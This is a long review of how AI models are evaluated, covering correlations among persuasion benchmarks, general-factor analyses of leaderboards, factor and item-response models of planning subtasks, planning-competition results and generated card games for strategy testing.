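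Here the task seemed to matter more than the scoring. Tests of honest argument agreed fairly well with one another (0.56). Tests of manipulation showed almost no agreement with one another (0.03) or with the tests of honest argument (0.06). Tests that shared a type of scorer, such as a grading model, agreed slightly less than tests that did not, which is the reverse of Desai and colleagues' finding about format. But there were only eight tests, and none of the groupings was significant after Dementaviciute and colleagues corrected for trying 18 of them.

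Fifteen models is also a small sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), which compares safety benchmarks for AI agents, shows how a small sample can mislead. Two of the safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, suggesting a trade-off between them, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

Persuasion tests disagreed partly because some models would not follow the instructions. One test requires a model to argue for a false claim, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64 per cent of its attempts. When it did argue as instructed, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. Counting only the attempts in which models argued as instructed raised this test's average correlation with the other reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38. An AI model's low score on a task that looks harmful could reflect either inability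 or unwillingness. Psychologists rarely face this ambiguity with human candidates at an assessment centre, who nearly always want to do well.

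## A frontier leaderboard and its general factor

Scores on different persuasion tests were barely correlated. On most leaderboards, by contrast, a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on all of them. Because of this general-factor pattern, a high score on a planning benchmark may only show how good the model is overall.

Researchers have known about this pattern in language models for several years. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual figure for people as 40 to 60 per cent. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the models' general factor "achievement" rather than intelligence, because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

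### Twelve benchmarks and one ranking

Newer benchmarks often imitate paid work, and their designers hope to measure something that exam questions miss. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether these benchmarks do so, using a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs every model through the same harness. The leaderboard lists configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, so a model can appear several times. On 6 July 2026, 421 configurations had scores on enough of the twelve benchmarks Zhu chose, but the main results come from the 96 with scores on all twelve.

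Four of the twelve benchmarks involve paid or agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. In GDPval, judges compare models' work on professional tasks. Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of jobs on a computer's command line. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, the model deals with a simulated customer and must leave a database in the correct state without breaking company policy. These four require more planning than most of the other eight, though none is labelled a planning test. The other eight cover science, general knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions.

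The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair correlated positively. The work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, so the evidence for their discriminant validity is weak.

Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors the scores contain. The analyst first calculates an eigenvalue for each dimension in the table of correlations. The eigenvalue measures how much of the variance that dimension captures, and with twelve benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to 12. The analyst then repeats the calculation for many tables of the same size filled with random numbers, and keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95 per cent of the corresponding random ones. The largest eigenvalue in Zhu's data was 9.53, above the 1.79 needed. The next was 0.91, below the 1.57 needed, so Zhu kept one factor.

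A single dimension captures 79 per cent of the total variance (9.53 out of 12). Zhu's headline figure, 74.5 per cent, is the first factor's share of the common variance, the variance that the benchmarks share. Zhu extracted three factors to calculate it, because a single factor would account for all the common variance by definition. Parallel analysis did not support three factors, so the exact percentage matters less than the first factor being much larger than the others.

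Krakauer suggests that the general factor is weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. In his data, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released from September 2024 onwards, but the later group contained only four models. Zhu's larger and more recent sample shows no sign that the general factor is disappearing, though Zhu used different benchmarks.

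### Removing the effect of release date

Two traits can correlate only because both increase over time. Among children aged 5 to 15, for example, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Newer AI models are better at nearly everything, so scores on different benchmarks could also correlate only because of release date.

In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variance in the first factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then fitted a straight-line trend to each benchmark, subtracted the score expected for each model's release date, and repeated the factor analysis on what was left. The first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, a drop of 14.9 points (95 per cent interval −5.3 to 32.7). The true change could therefore be zero or more than twice the estimate.

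Zhu had written down the hypotheses and pass marks about an hour before downloading the data. The pass mark for this drop was 15 points, so Zhu reported a narrow failure. But Zhu had originally planned to use one row per model rather than one per configuration. With one row per model, the 89 models with complete data gave a first-factor share of 90.2 per cent and a drop of 24.1 points, which would have passed.

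Zhu also removed the effect of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for the 58 configurations where it was known. Removing the effect of release date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, but removing both effects lowered it by only 9.3. The share is measured relative to the other two factors, so it can rise if they shrink faster than the first. It is therefore a poor measure of how much agreement remains between benchmarks.

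Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five older benchmarks. The first component's share of total variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. Release date evidently explains some but not all of the agreement among the benchmarks.

However, subtracting the trend does not isolate a general ability. Newer models have better training data and methods, so the adjustment also removes real improvement. It doesn't remove other shared causes, such as model size. When a developer releases a small model and a large one on the same day, the large one usually does better on every benchmark.

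### Two tests of the work benchmarks

Parallel analysis still supported only one factor after the adjustment for date, so the four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

The work benchmarks did group together when Zhu extracted three factors anyway, loading on the same factor at 0.50 to 1.01. But AA-Omniscience, a general-knowledge test that penalises wrong answers, loaded on that factor at 0.69, higher than τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, which are half of the work benchmarks. "Ability to do paid work" is therefore a doubtful name for the factor. The factor also correlated at 0.67 with one of the other two, so even the three-factor solution does not show a clearly separate ability.

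In the other test, Zhu predicted scores on one benchmark from scores on the other eleven, in two ways. One prediction used only a model's average score on the eleven, and the other used three factor scores calculated from those benchmarks. Zhu fitted each prediction formula on four fifths of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every configuration had been in the test group.

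With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages extreme weights, the average alone explained 77 per cent of the variance in the work benchmarks, and the three factors explained 81 per cent. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1.

The result depended on the prediction method:

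| Method | Fall in squared error from using three factors |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression (linear) | 0.037 |
| Elastic net (linear) | 0.036 |
| Gradient boosting (trees) | −0.18 |
| Random forest (trees) | −0.23 |

The tree methods, which predict a score by repeatedly splitting the configurations into groups, made much worse predictions when they used three factors. Zhu points out that they were also less accurate than ridge regression when given only the average, and that 96 configurations may be too few for them to use three factors well. This explanation is plausible, but the small gain still depends on choosing a linear method.

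The gain also doesn't show that work benchmarks measure something special, because with ridge regression the three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks by slightly more, 0.048 on average. The average score therefore misses some information about the whole set of benchmarks. Zhu did not hide all four work benchmarks at once, so when predicting one of them, the formula could still use the other three.

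The plain average measured general strength surprisingly well. By itself, the first of the three factors explained only 11 per cent of the variance in the work benchmarks. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine this factor's direction, which is another reason not to read much into its exact share of the variance.

### Why both results can be true

Zhu found too little evidence for a second factor, yet using several factors improved the predictions. These results are compatible because a factor can improve predictions even when it is much too small for parallel analysis to detect. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, which left 2.47 for the other eleven dimensions. To be detected, a second factor would have needed an eigenvalue of 1.57, nearly two thirds of that remainder.

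Suppose, with invented numbers, that four work benchmarks in a set of twelve correlate with one another at 0.85, and all other pairs correlate at 0.75. The work benchmarks then have something extra in common, but the second eigenvalue is only about 0.45, so parallel analysis would miss this extra factor. Testing more models would not help, because the eigenvalues of random numbers are close to 1 even in a very large table.

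An analyst who predicts one of these work benchmarks from the average of the other eleven benchmarks would explain about 78 per cent of its variance. Giving the other three work benchmarks their own weight would raise that to about 81 per cent and reduce the squared error by 0.037, which happens to match Zhu's result. A real but modest ability could therefore pass the predictive test even if it failed the structural one.

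Zhu recommends that benchmark designers run both tests. For a new planning benchmark, they would first remove the effect of release date and check whether its scores group with those from other planning tests. They would then check whether several factors predict its scores better than an overall average does. The extra accuracy would support the label "planning" only if it came specifically from other planning tests, since Zhu's results show that adding factors can improve predictions for almost any benchmark.

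### Model size

Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but researchers can study the effect of size in open models. Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the common variance, and model size, measured in parameters, explained about 47 per cent of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concluded that the general factor is best understood as a proxy for size.

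Model size explained less than half of the variance in the general factor. When Kearns subtracted the score expected for each model's size from its actual score, the average correlation between puzzle sets fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Larger models do better on most puzzles, but among models of the same size, those that do well on one puzzle set also tend to do well on others.

Kearns also built size into the factor analysis and rescaled the scores to fit an S-shaped curve. Two factors of similar importance, with 41 and 36 per cent of the common variance, then replaced the dominant one. The rescaling caused this change, because the rescaled scores gave almost the same split (41 and 37 per cent) without any information about size. Zhu had originally misread the result as an effect of size, and used it to set the 15-point pass mark for release date.

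A smaller factor in Kearns's analysis covered puzzles that require keeping track of a situation over several steps, such as following objects as people swap them. This sounds like part of planning, but mostly the largest models scored highly on this factor, and puzzles that only large models can solve will tend to group together even if they require different skills.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed individual answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the same leaderboard. It compared a statistical model with only a general factor to one that also had a factor for each benchmark. Adding the benchmark factors raised the AUC for predicting held-out answers from 0.90 to 0.95, so the general factor alone missed some of the predictable variation in the answers.

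Model size was strongly related to the general factor but only weakly related to most of the benchmark-specific factors. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor and changes of between −0.08 and 0.13 on five of the six specific factors. The sixth, for MMLU-Pro, which tests a lot of factual knowledge, rose by 0.52. If a planning benchmark behaved like the other five, larger models' higher scores on it would mostly reflect general strength rather than anything specific to planning.

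### A general ability or shared progress

Some researchers use the general factor to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines 41 benchmarks into a single index of general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses models tested on more than one benchmark to place all the models and benchmarks on one scale. The estimated capabilities rise roughly linearly over time, even though the method uses no information about dates or training compute.

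Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, only a little higher than the 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that including models with a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations, since a 2019 model will score below a 2025 one on almost any benchmark.

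Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for variation in scores that the general factor doesn't explain. The first component captured about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored highly on it if, relative to their general level, they did well on agentic tasks, including a factory-building game, but poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

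Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all the skills at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The second component is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding apparently did not make its models equally strong at advanced mathematics.

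Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. As Krakauer explains, a general factor in test scores does not prove that a single mental capacity causes it. Tests might correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small processes, or because different abilities help one another develop. In language models, overlapping training data could have the same effect.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for a common ability. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave 61 open models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it. The average agreement between rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. After this training, one component explained 86 per cent of the variance. Much of the earlier disagreement may therefore have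 come from models being unequally prepared for particular tests.

Models given equal preparation can still differ in size and in the amount of earlier training, and those differences could account for the remaining component. The experiment also measured performance after practice, which can differ from performance without it.

In Hardy and colleagues' data, by contrast, instruction-tuned models, which had extra training in following users' requests, scored 1.82 higher than other models on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark but 0.22 lower on the general factor. The models may have differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that developers can improve one skill a lot without improving the rest.

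The cause of the general factor matters when an evaluator uses a general index to judge how well a model might plan in untested situations. If one ability drives most performance, the index should remain a useful guide even when developers change what they train on. But if skills have risen together only because developers worked on all of them, heavy training on one kind of planning could make a model far more capable there than its index suggests.

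## Planning problems: one ability, two abilities or eight tasks

The work benchmarks on Zhu's leaderboard require coding, tool use and knowledge as well as planning, so a low score on one of them is weak evidence of poor planning. Symbolic planning problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi, leave out most of these other requirements. Each problem includes every relevant fact, and a program can check whether a proposed plan works.

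### A small delivery problem

Suppose a van and a parcel are both in town A. Roads connect A to B and B to C, but no road leads to island D. The goal is to get the parcel to C.

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, here the positions of the van and the parcel. An action changes the state, but only if its preconditions hold. Loading requires the van and the parcel to be in the same place, driving requires a road, and unloading requires the parcel to be in the van. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the final state meets the goal. The shortest valid plan here is to load the parcel, drive to B, drive to C and unload it.

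A state is reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it from the start. The van can be in any of three towns, and the parcel can be in any of those towns or in the van, which makes 12 reachable states. The parcel is not on the island in any of them, so the action of unloading it there can never apply. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan. "The parcel is in the van" and "the van is in B" are both landmarks.

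A solver can check whether an action is possible now from the current state alone, but showing that something can never happen requires an argument that covers every reachable state. The number of states grows quickly. This problem has over three million states with ten parcels instead of one.

### Eight subtasks and three formulas

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how many abilities account for AI models' scores on planning problems. It uses ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark with eight subtasks of 130 questions each. The questions come from 13 domains, or kinds of planning problem, such as logistics. Models write free-form answers, which a program checks.

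| Subtask | Example from the delivery problem |
|---|---|
| Applicable actions | List everything that is possible now (load the parcel, drive to B) |
| State progression | What changes when the van loads the parcel? |
| Plan validation | Which step of a faulty plan fails first? |
| Justification | Which steps could a plan do without? |
| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? |
| Fact reachability | Name a fact that can never become true |
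| Action reachability | Name an action that can never apply |
| Landmarks | Name a fact that every valid plan must make true |

The main analysis covered nine open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. Each model answered in three ways: directly, after reasoning in writing (chain-of-thought), and in a harness where it kept files of states to explore, states already visited and dead ends. This produced 27 sets of answers.

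Huang and colleagues then compared several formulas for the chance that a model answers a question correctly. Below, i is a model run in one of the three ways, j is a question, and σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With one planning ability, the formula is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j)$$

With two abilities that can offset each other, it is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} + \theta_{i2} - d_j)$$

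With two abilities that cannot, each has its own difficulty and the two chances multiply:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \times \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2})$$

Suppose a model has abilities of 3 and −3, and every difficulty is zero. If the abilities can offset each other, the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. If they can't, its chance is about 4.5 per cent.

### A small gap in fit

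Huang and colleagues compared the formulas by hiding some of the answers and predicting them from the rest. They also calculated AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Lower values are better in every column except accuracy.

| Formula | Error on hidden answers | Accuracy on hidden answers | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.357 | 84.7% | 21,245 | 21,460 |
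| Two, can offset each other | 0.353 | 84.7% | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| Two, cannot offset each other | 0.325 | 86.1% | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| Four, cannot offset each other | 0.319 | 86.3% | 24,773 | 25,632 |

Huang and colleagues chose the version with two abilities that cannot offset each other, which had the lowest AIC and BIC. Its BIC is only 51.7 points lower than the one-ability version's, and even that depends on how they counted the sample. BIC adds a penalty of ln(n) points per parameter, where n is the sample size, and the published figures imply that n was 9, the number of AI models. The one-ability version would have the lower BIC for any n of ten or more. If n were 27, the number of sets of answers, the penalty for the 1,089 parameters that come with the second ability would grow by about 1,200 points.

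Neither criterion suits this case well, because the fitting method holds most parameters close to zero, so counting them overstates how complex the formula is. The predictions of hidden answers are better evidence, and they favour two abilities over one. But the formula was fitted to other answers from the same models and to other models' answers to the same questions. Nobody hid a whole subtask or domain to test whether the two abilities would predict the answers in it.

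The comparison also can't rule out that the abilities offset each other. The formula that allows this uses θ₁ and θ₂ only as a sum, which acts as a single ability. It is therefore the one-ability formula with redundant parameters, and could hardly have predicted better. A fair comparison would use a formula that lets each question depend more on one ability than on the other.

### Checking steps and listing possibilities

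On average, plan validation, state progression and applicable actions were hard mainly on the dimension Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning, the ability to check what is possible now and what an action changes. Fact reachability, action reachability and landmarks were hard mainly on the other dimension, structural enumeration, the ability to work out what can and cannot happen across all the states. Choosing the next action drew a little on both, and justification was easy on both.

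The labels don't fit perfectly. Listing the applicable actions was the hardest subtask for operational reasoning, but for structural enumeration it was also harder (1.06) than fact reachability (0.50) or landmarks (0.64).

Huang and colleagues estimated how each ability changed with model size and with the way the model ran:

| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
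| One unit of log model size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Chain-of-thought instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Scratchpad files instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

They conclude that larger models and longer reasoning improve one kind of planning and leave the other unchanged. But they had already used model size and running method as predictors when estimating the abilities, so the table describes the fitted formula more than it independently tests the conclusion.

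Scores can also vary when an ability is flat. With chain-of-thought, the strongest model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, correctly answered 56.9 per cent of the fact-reachability questions and 53.8 per cent of the landmark questions, compared with averages across models of 28.5 and 29.3 per cent. In the formula, these gains come from operational reasoning, which can raise scores on both kinds of subtask because a model needs both abilities to answer.

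### Supplying the missing list

If structural enumeration is a real bottleneck, giving a model the list it failed to produce should help. Huang and colleagues had a planning program work out which facts and actions were reachable in each problem, and added the result to the question. They compared this with asking the model to write its own program to explore the states, and with letting it review its earlier mistakes. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen3.5 27B:

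| Subtask | Chain-of-thought | Own program | Supplied list | Reviewing mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact reachability | 56.9 | 35.4 | 70.0 | 63.1 |
| Landmarks | 53.8 | 22.3 | 52.3 | 65.4 |
| Action reachability | 6.9 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| Applicable actions | 39.2 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| State progression | 76.2 | 13.1 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Plan validation | 93.1 | 55.4 | 94.6 | 96.2 |

Putting the results back into the two-ability formula showed that the supplied list had raised structural enumeration (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.80) but did not clearly change operational reasoning. A subtly false list cut accuracy on fact reachability by 22.8 points compared with no list, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 gave similar results.

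This is the best evidence for the second dimension, because an experiment improved one ability and not the other. But nearly all of the gain came from fact reachability. Landmarks probably didn't improve because a list of reachable facts doesn't show which of them every plan must achieve. The result for action reachability is harder to explain. A model given a list of every action that can ever apply only has to name one that isn't on it, yet accuracy rose only to 10 per cent. Huang and colleagues summarised some very long lists, which may partly explain the low accuracy, but failure to list the actions can't be the whole problem.

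Reviewing mistakes also improved structural enumeration by a similar amount, and it improved operational reasoning. A general improvement in how the model works can therefore improve structural enumeration, which was supposedly hard to improve, without any list.

### Writing an answer or judging one

The question format made a large difference to accuracy. Models were right about 3 per cent of the time when they had to name an action that can never apply, but about 63 per cent of the time when they only had to say yes or no about a given action.

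| Subtask | Written answer | Yes or no | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan validation | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| State progression | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Fact reachability | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Landmarks | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Applicable actions | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Action reachability | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.25 on the multiple-choice ones, so 0.63 is also a weak result. But an evaluator using only multiple choice would conclude that models handle action reachability about as well as fact reachability, while one using only written answers would conclude that they can barely handle action reachability.

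Huang and colleagues found that the gap between yes-or-no and written accuracy grew with a subtask's difficulty on structural enumeration, with a rank correlation of 0.94. They take this as a sign that structural enumeration is about finding answers, which the closed formats supply. The correlation is less informative than it looks, because yes-or-no accuracy varies fairly little between subtasks. The gap is therefore large mainly where written accuracy is low, and low written accuracy is also what makes a subtask count as difficult. The largest gap is for listing applicable actions, which is supposed to be an operational subtask, but a model may need to produce a complete list, and one omission makes the answer wrong.

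Evidence from inside the models supports Huang and colleagues somewhat better. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen3.5 models to tell whether a candidate answer was valid. It was right 66 per cent of the time on average, while the models' stated judgements were right only 50 per cent of the time. The classifier reached 88 per cent for state progression, 71 per cent for fact reachability, and only about 58 per cent for landmarks and action reachability. The models therefore seem to hold less usable information about the last two subtasks, even when they are given a candidate answer.

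### Two traits or two groups of subtasks

Even if two dimensions predict the answers better than one, the dimensions may be groups of similar subtasks rather than planning traits. Only three subtasks clearly define each dimension, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the way the benchmark divides planning into subtasks may have shaped the result. When they shuffled the subtask labels, the fit got worse in all 1,000 trials. This confirms that questions from the same subtask have something in common, but a task effect would also produce this result.

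The subtasks differ in the form of the answer as well as in the reasoning. Of the eight subtasks, only fact reachability, action reachability and landmarks call for one item "or None". A model that answers "None" too rarely or too often would do badly on these three, which are also the three that make up structural enumeration.

Models may be reluctant to say that a problem has no solution. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 planning problems, ten of which were unsolvable. The best set-up solved 78 per cent of the solvable problems when it had to write a whole plan, but the models recognised unsolvable ones in under 10 per cent of attempts. They also almost never called a solvable problem unsolvable. Recognising that no plan exists requires reasoning about all reachable states, so the result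 fits a weakness in structural enumeration, but it fits equally well with a habit of always offering a plan.

Scores may also agree because they come from the same planning domain, and Huang and colleagues had the data to examine this. Their 13 domains could have served as the methods in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with the reasoning abilities as the traits. If structural enumeration is a trait, a model that is good at reachability in logistics should also be good at landmarks in block stacking, beyond what its overall strength predicts. If scores depend on the domain instead, the model's reachability score in logistics should agree better with its other logistics scores. But none of the formulas had a term for the domain, so domain-specific ability could be hidden in either dimension or in the unexplained part of the scores.

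Overall strength matters in planning problems too. In an earlier version of the analysis, one component explained 61.9 per cent of the variance in the models' subtask scores and a second explained 24.8 per cent. This looks more like a large general factor and a smaller second one than like two equal abilities.

### Stronger models and different domains

Huang and colleagues tested models with at most about 27 billion parameters and left out proprietary systems, partly because of cost. So their results don't show that the best AI systems are weak at structural enumeration, or that those systems have the same two dimensions.

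Stronger models had already become good at planning. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, later updated with newer models), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some of the block-stacking problems had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of over 1,000 steps. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than Scorpion Maidu (234), the best of the three specialised planning programs tested. The planning programs had 30 minutes per problem on one processor, and the language models used far more computing power.

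Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the problems with random letters to check whether models relied on familiar words. This change doesn't affect a planning program.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
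| Miconic (lifts) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu have similar total scores but do well in different domains. Gemini solved nearly twice as many Childsnack problems as Scorpion Maidu but about half as many Rovers problems. Across the eight domains, Gemini's scores correlate at 0.89 with GPT-5's and at 0.23 with Scorpion Maidu's. A domain that is hard for one kind of system can therefore be easy for another, so "good at planning" is a poor summary of what either kind can do.

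The ranking is more consistent across domains when only language models are compared. In a generalizability analysis of the five best language models' scores, the variance due to overall strength is about 23 and the variance due to the model-by-domain interaction is about 18, so a ranking from one domain would have a reliability of about 0.56, and a ranking from all eight about 0.91. These figures are rough, because three of the five models are successive versions of Gemini and the interaction includes random variation between runs. But they suggest that one planning domain is too few and that eight similar ones may be enough, if the goal is to rank general-purpose language models on problems of this sort.

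Training on particular domains can break this pattern. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) built a set of 40,000 solved problems from ten domains and trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on most of them. The model produced valid plans for 82.9 per cent of new problems from those ten domains, but for none of the 500 problems from two other domains. Renaming the symbols or removing brackets and time stamps from the plans also lowered its scores sharply, although neither change affects a plan's logic. Further training that rewarded valid plans did not help in the new domains.

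An evaluator who tested this model only in its ten domains would have found a consistent and apparently general planning ability. The study covers one small model and single training runs, so it doesn't show that large models fail in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of its 245 solutions when the names became random. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised the original puzzle anyway in four of the eight domains. It never did in the other four, where it lost only seven solutions.

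Previous work also found differences between domains. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine earlier models, which did well at stacking blocks and running lifts but poorly at mixing drinks and tidying a house. They could not tell whether the models had reasoned about the easier domains or remembered them from training.

Scores also vary with the harness. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues let the same models act step by step through software tools, the best success rate on solvable problems fell from 78 to 40 per cent. This version is in principle no harder, because an agent can read the whole problem, write a plan and then carry it out. But the agents rarely checked the current state before acting, and most failures came from attempting an impossible action, which ended the attempt.

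### Profiles built from rated demands

In all of these studies, researchers start from scores and try to work out which abilities produced them. Another approach is to start by rating how much of each ability a question demands, and then find the level of demand at which a model begins to fail.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 kinds of demand a question can make, each on a scale from 0 to 5 or above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, forming a collection called ADeLe. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it would get half the questions right, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. Unlike the factors in factor analysis, this estimate doesn't change when someone adds other AI models to the comparison.

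None of the 18 scales is specifically for planning. The closest is logical reasoning, which includes applying procedures and systematic steps. Other parts of planning fall under spatial reasoning and monitoring one's own thinking.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict performance on new tasks. For each of 15 models, they trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly. The average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks the program had never seen, and 0.75 on benchmarks it had never seen. Predicting from a model's average score alone would give an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing, because the prediction would be the same for every question.

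This is a harder test than any that the planning studies passed, but it doesn't show that the 18 abilities are separate. A good measure of general question difficulty would also predict many right and wrong answers, and six of the scales gave comparably good predictions. The collection also contains few questions that require acting over many steps, so it is weak evidence about planning.

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) had two language models rate about 19,500 benchmark questions on 18 capabilities. One was planning, defined as mapping out a strategy or a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The two models' ratings for planning correlated at 0.53. Their ratings for "prospective memory", remembering to do what one had planned, agreed so poorly that Prunty and colleagues dropped it.

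Prunty and colleagues then merged planning, procedural memory, mental simulation and spatial reasoning into one dimension, "action planning and simulation", because questions that demanded planning usually demanded the other three too. The four may still be distinct abilities, but the available questions gave no way to separate them. Separating planning from spatial reasoning, for example, would take some problems that need a long plan but little spatial reasoning, and others that need the reverse.

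On the merged dimension, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next highest of the six models scored 2.37, one of the largest gaps in the study. These scores still depend on how abilities are assumed to combine. Prunty and colleagues assumed that a weak ability counts for more than a strong one but doesn't decide the result alone, a rule between the two extremes that Huang and colleagues compared. They chose this rule because it let them recover the known abilities of 20 simulated models. But they had generated the simulated answers with the same rule, so the simulation couldn't show whether real models follow it.

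Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which capabilities mattered most in their work, and planning was among the top choices for nearly every activity. They combined weights from these answers with the models' profiles to score each model's suitability for activities such as researching or managing people. The scores are relative, not probabilities of success, and nobody has yet checked them against how well the models do the work.

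## Strategy games: ranking AI models on fifty generated games

Researchers usually test strategic reasoning by having AI models play games against one another or against a program. These games have an opponent, unlike planning tasks such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels.

### Problems with familiar games

A model may play a well-known game well because it has read about it. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tests AI models on six popular video games, including Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama whose dialogue fans have transcribed and posted online. Models whose output was closer to the fans' transcripts scored higher. This correlation disappeared once the researchers masked names, paraphrased the dialogue and required explicit reasoning. Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem in *GameBench* by choosing nine games whose strategy guides were unlikely to make up much of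 a model's training data. But later models may train on material about those games too. A fixed game also stops distinguishing between the best models once they play it almost perfectly.

A single game is also a single task, so which model scores higher can depend on the game. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on checkers and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.25, but on a game called beatMania, Flash scored 0.85 and Pro 0.20.

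Luck adds to the problem when models play only a few times. In *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), each model played each level of the video games five times. Even when one model won all five and another won none, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### A generator of card games

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates new card games, so that evaluators can always test models on games the models have not seen. Each game has two players, who cannot see each other's cards, and whatever one player wins the other loses. Most of the play is betting, but the generator also adds auctions, simultaneous choices, card swaps and secret roles. It rejects flawed games, such as those in which one seat wins more than 65 per cent of decided deals when both players move at random. It accepted 2,000 of the 12,351 games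 it tried.

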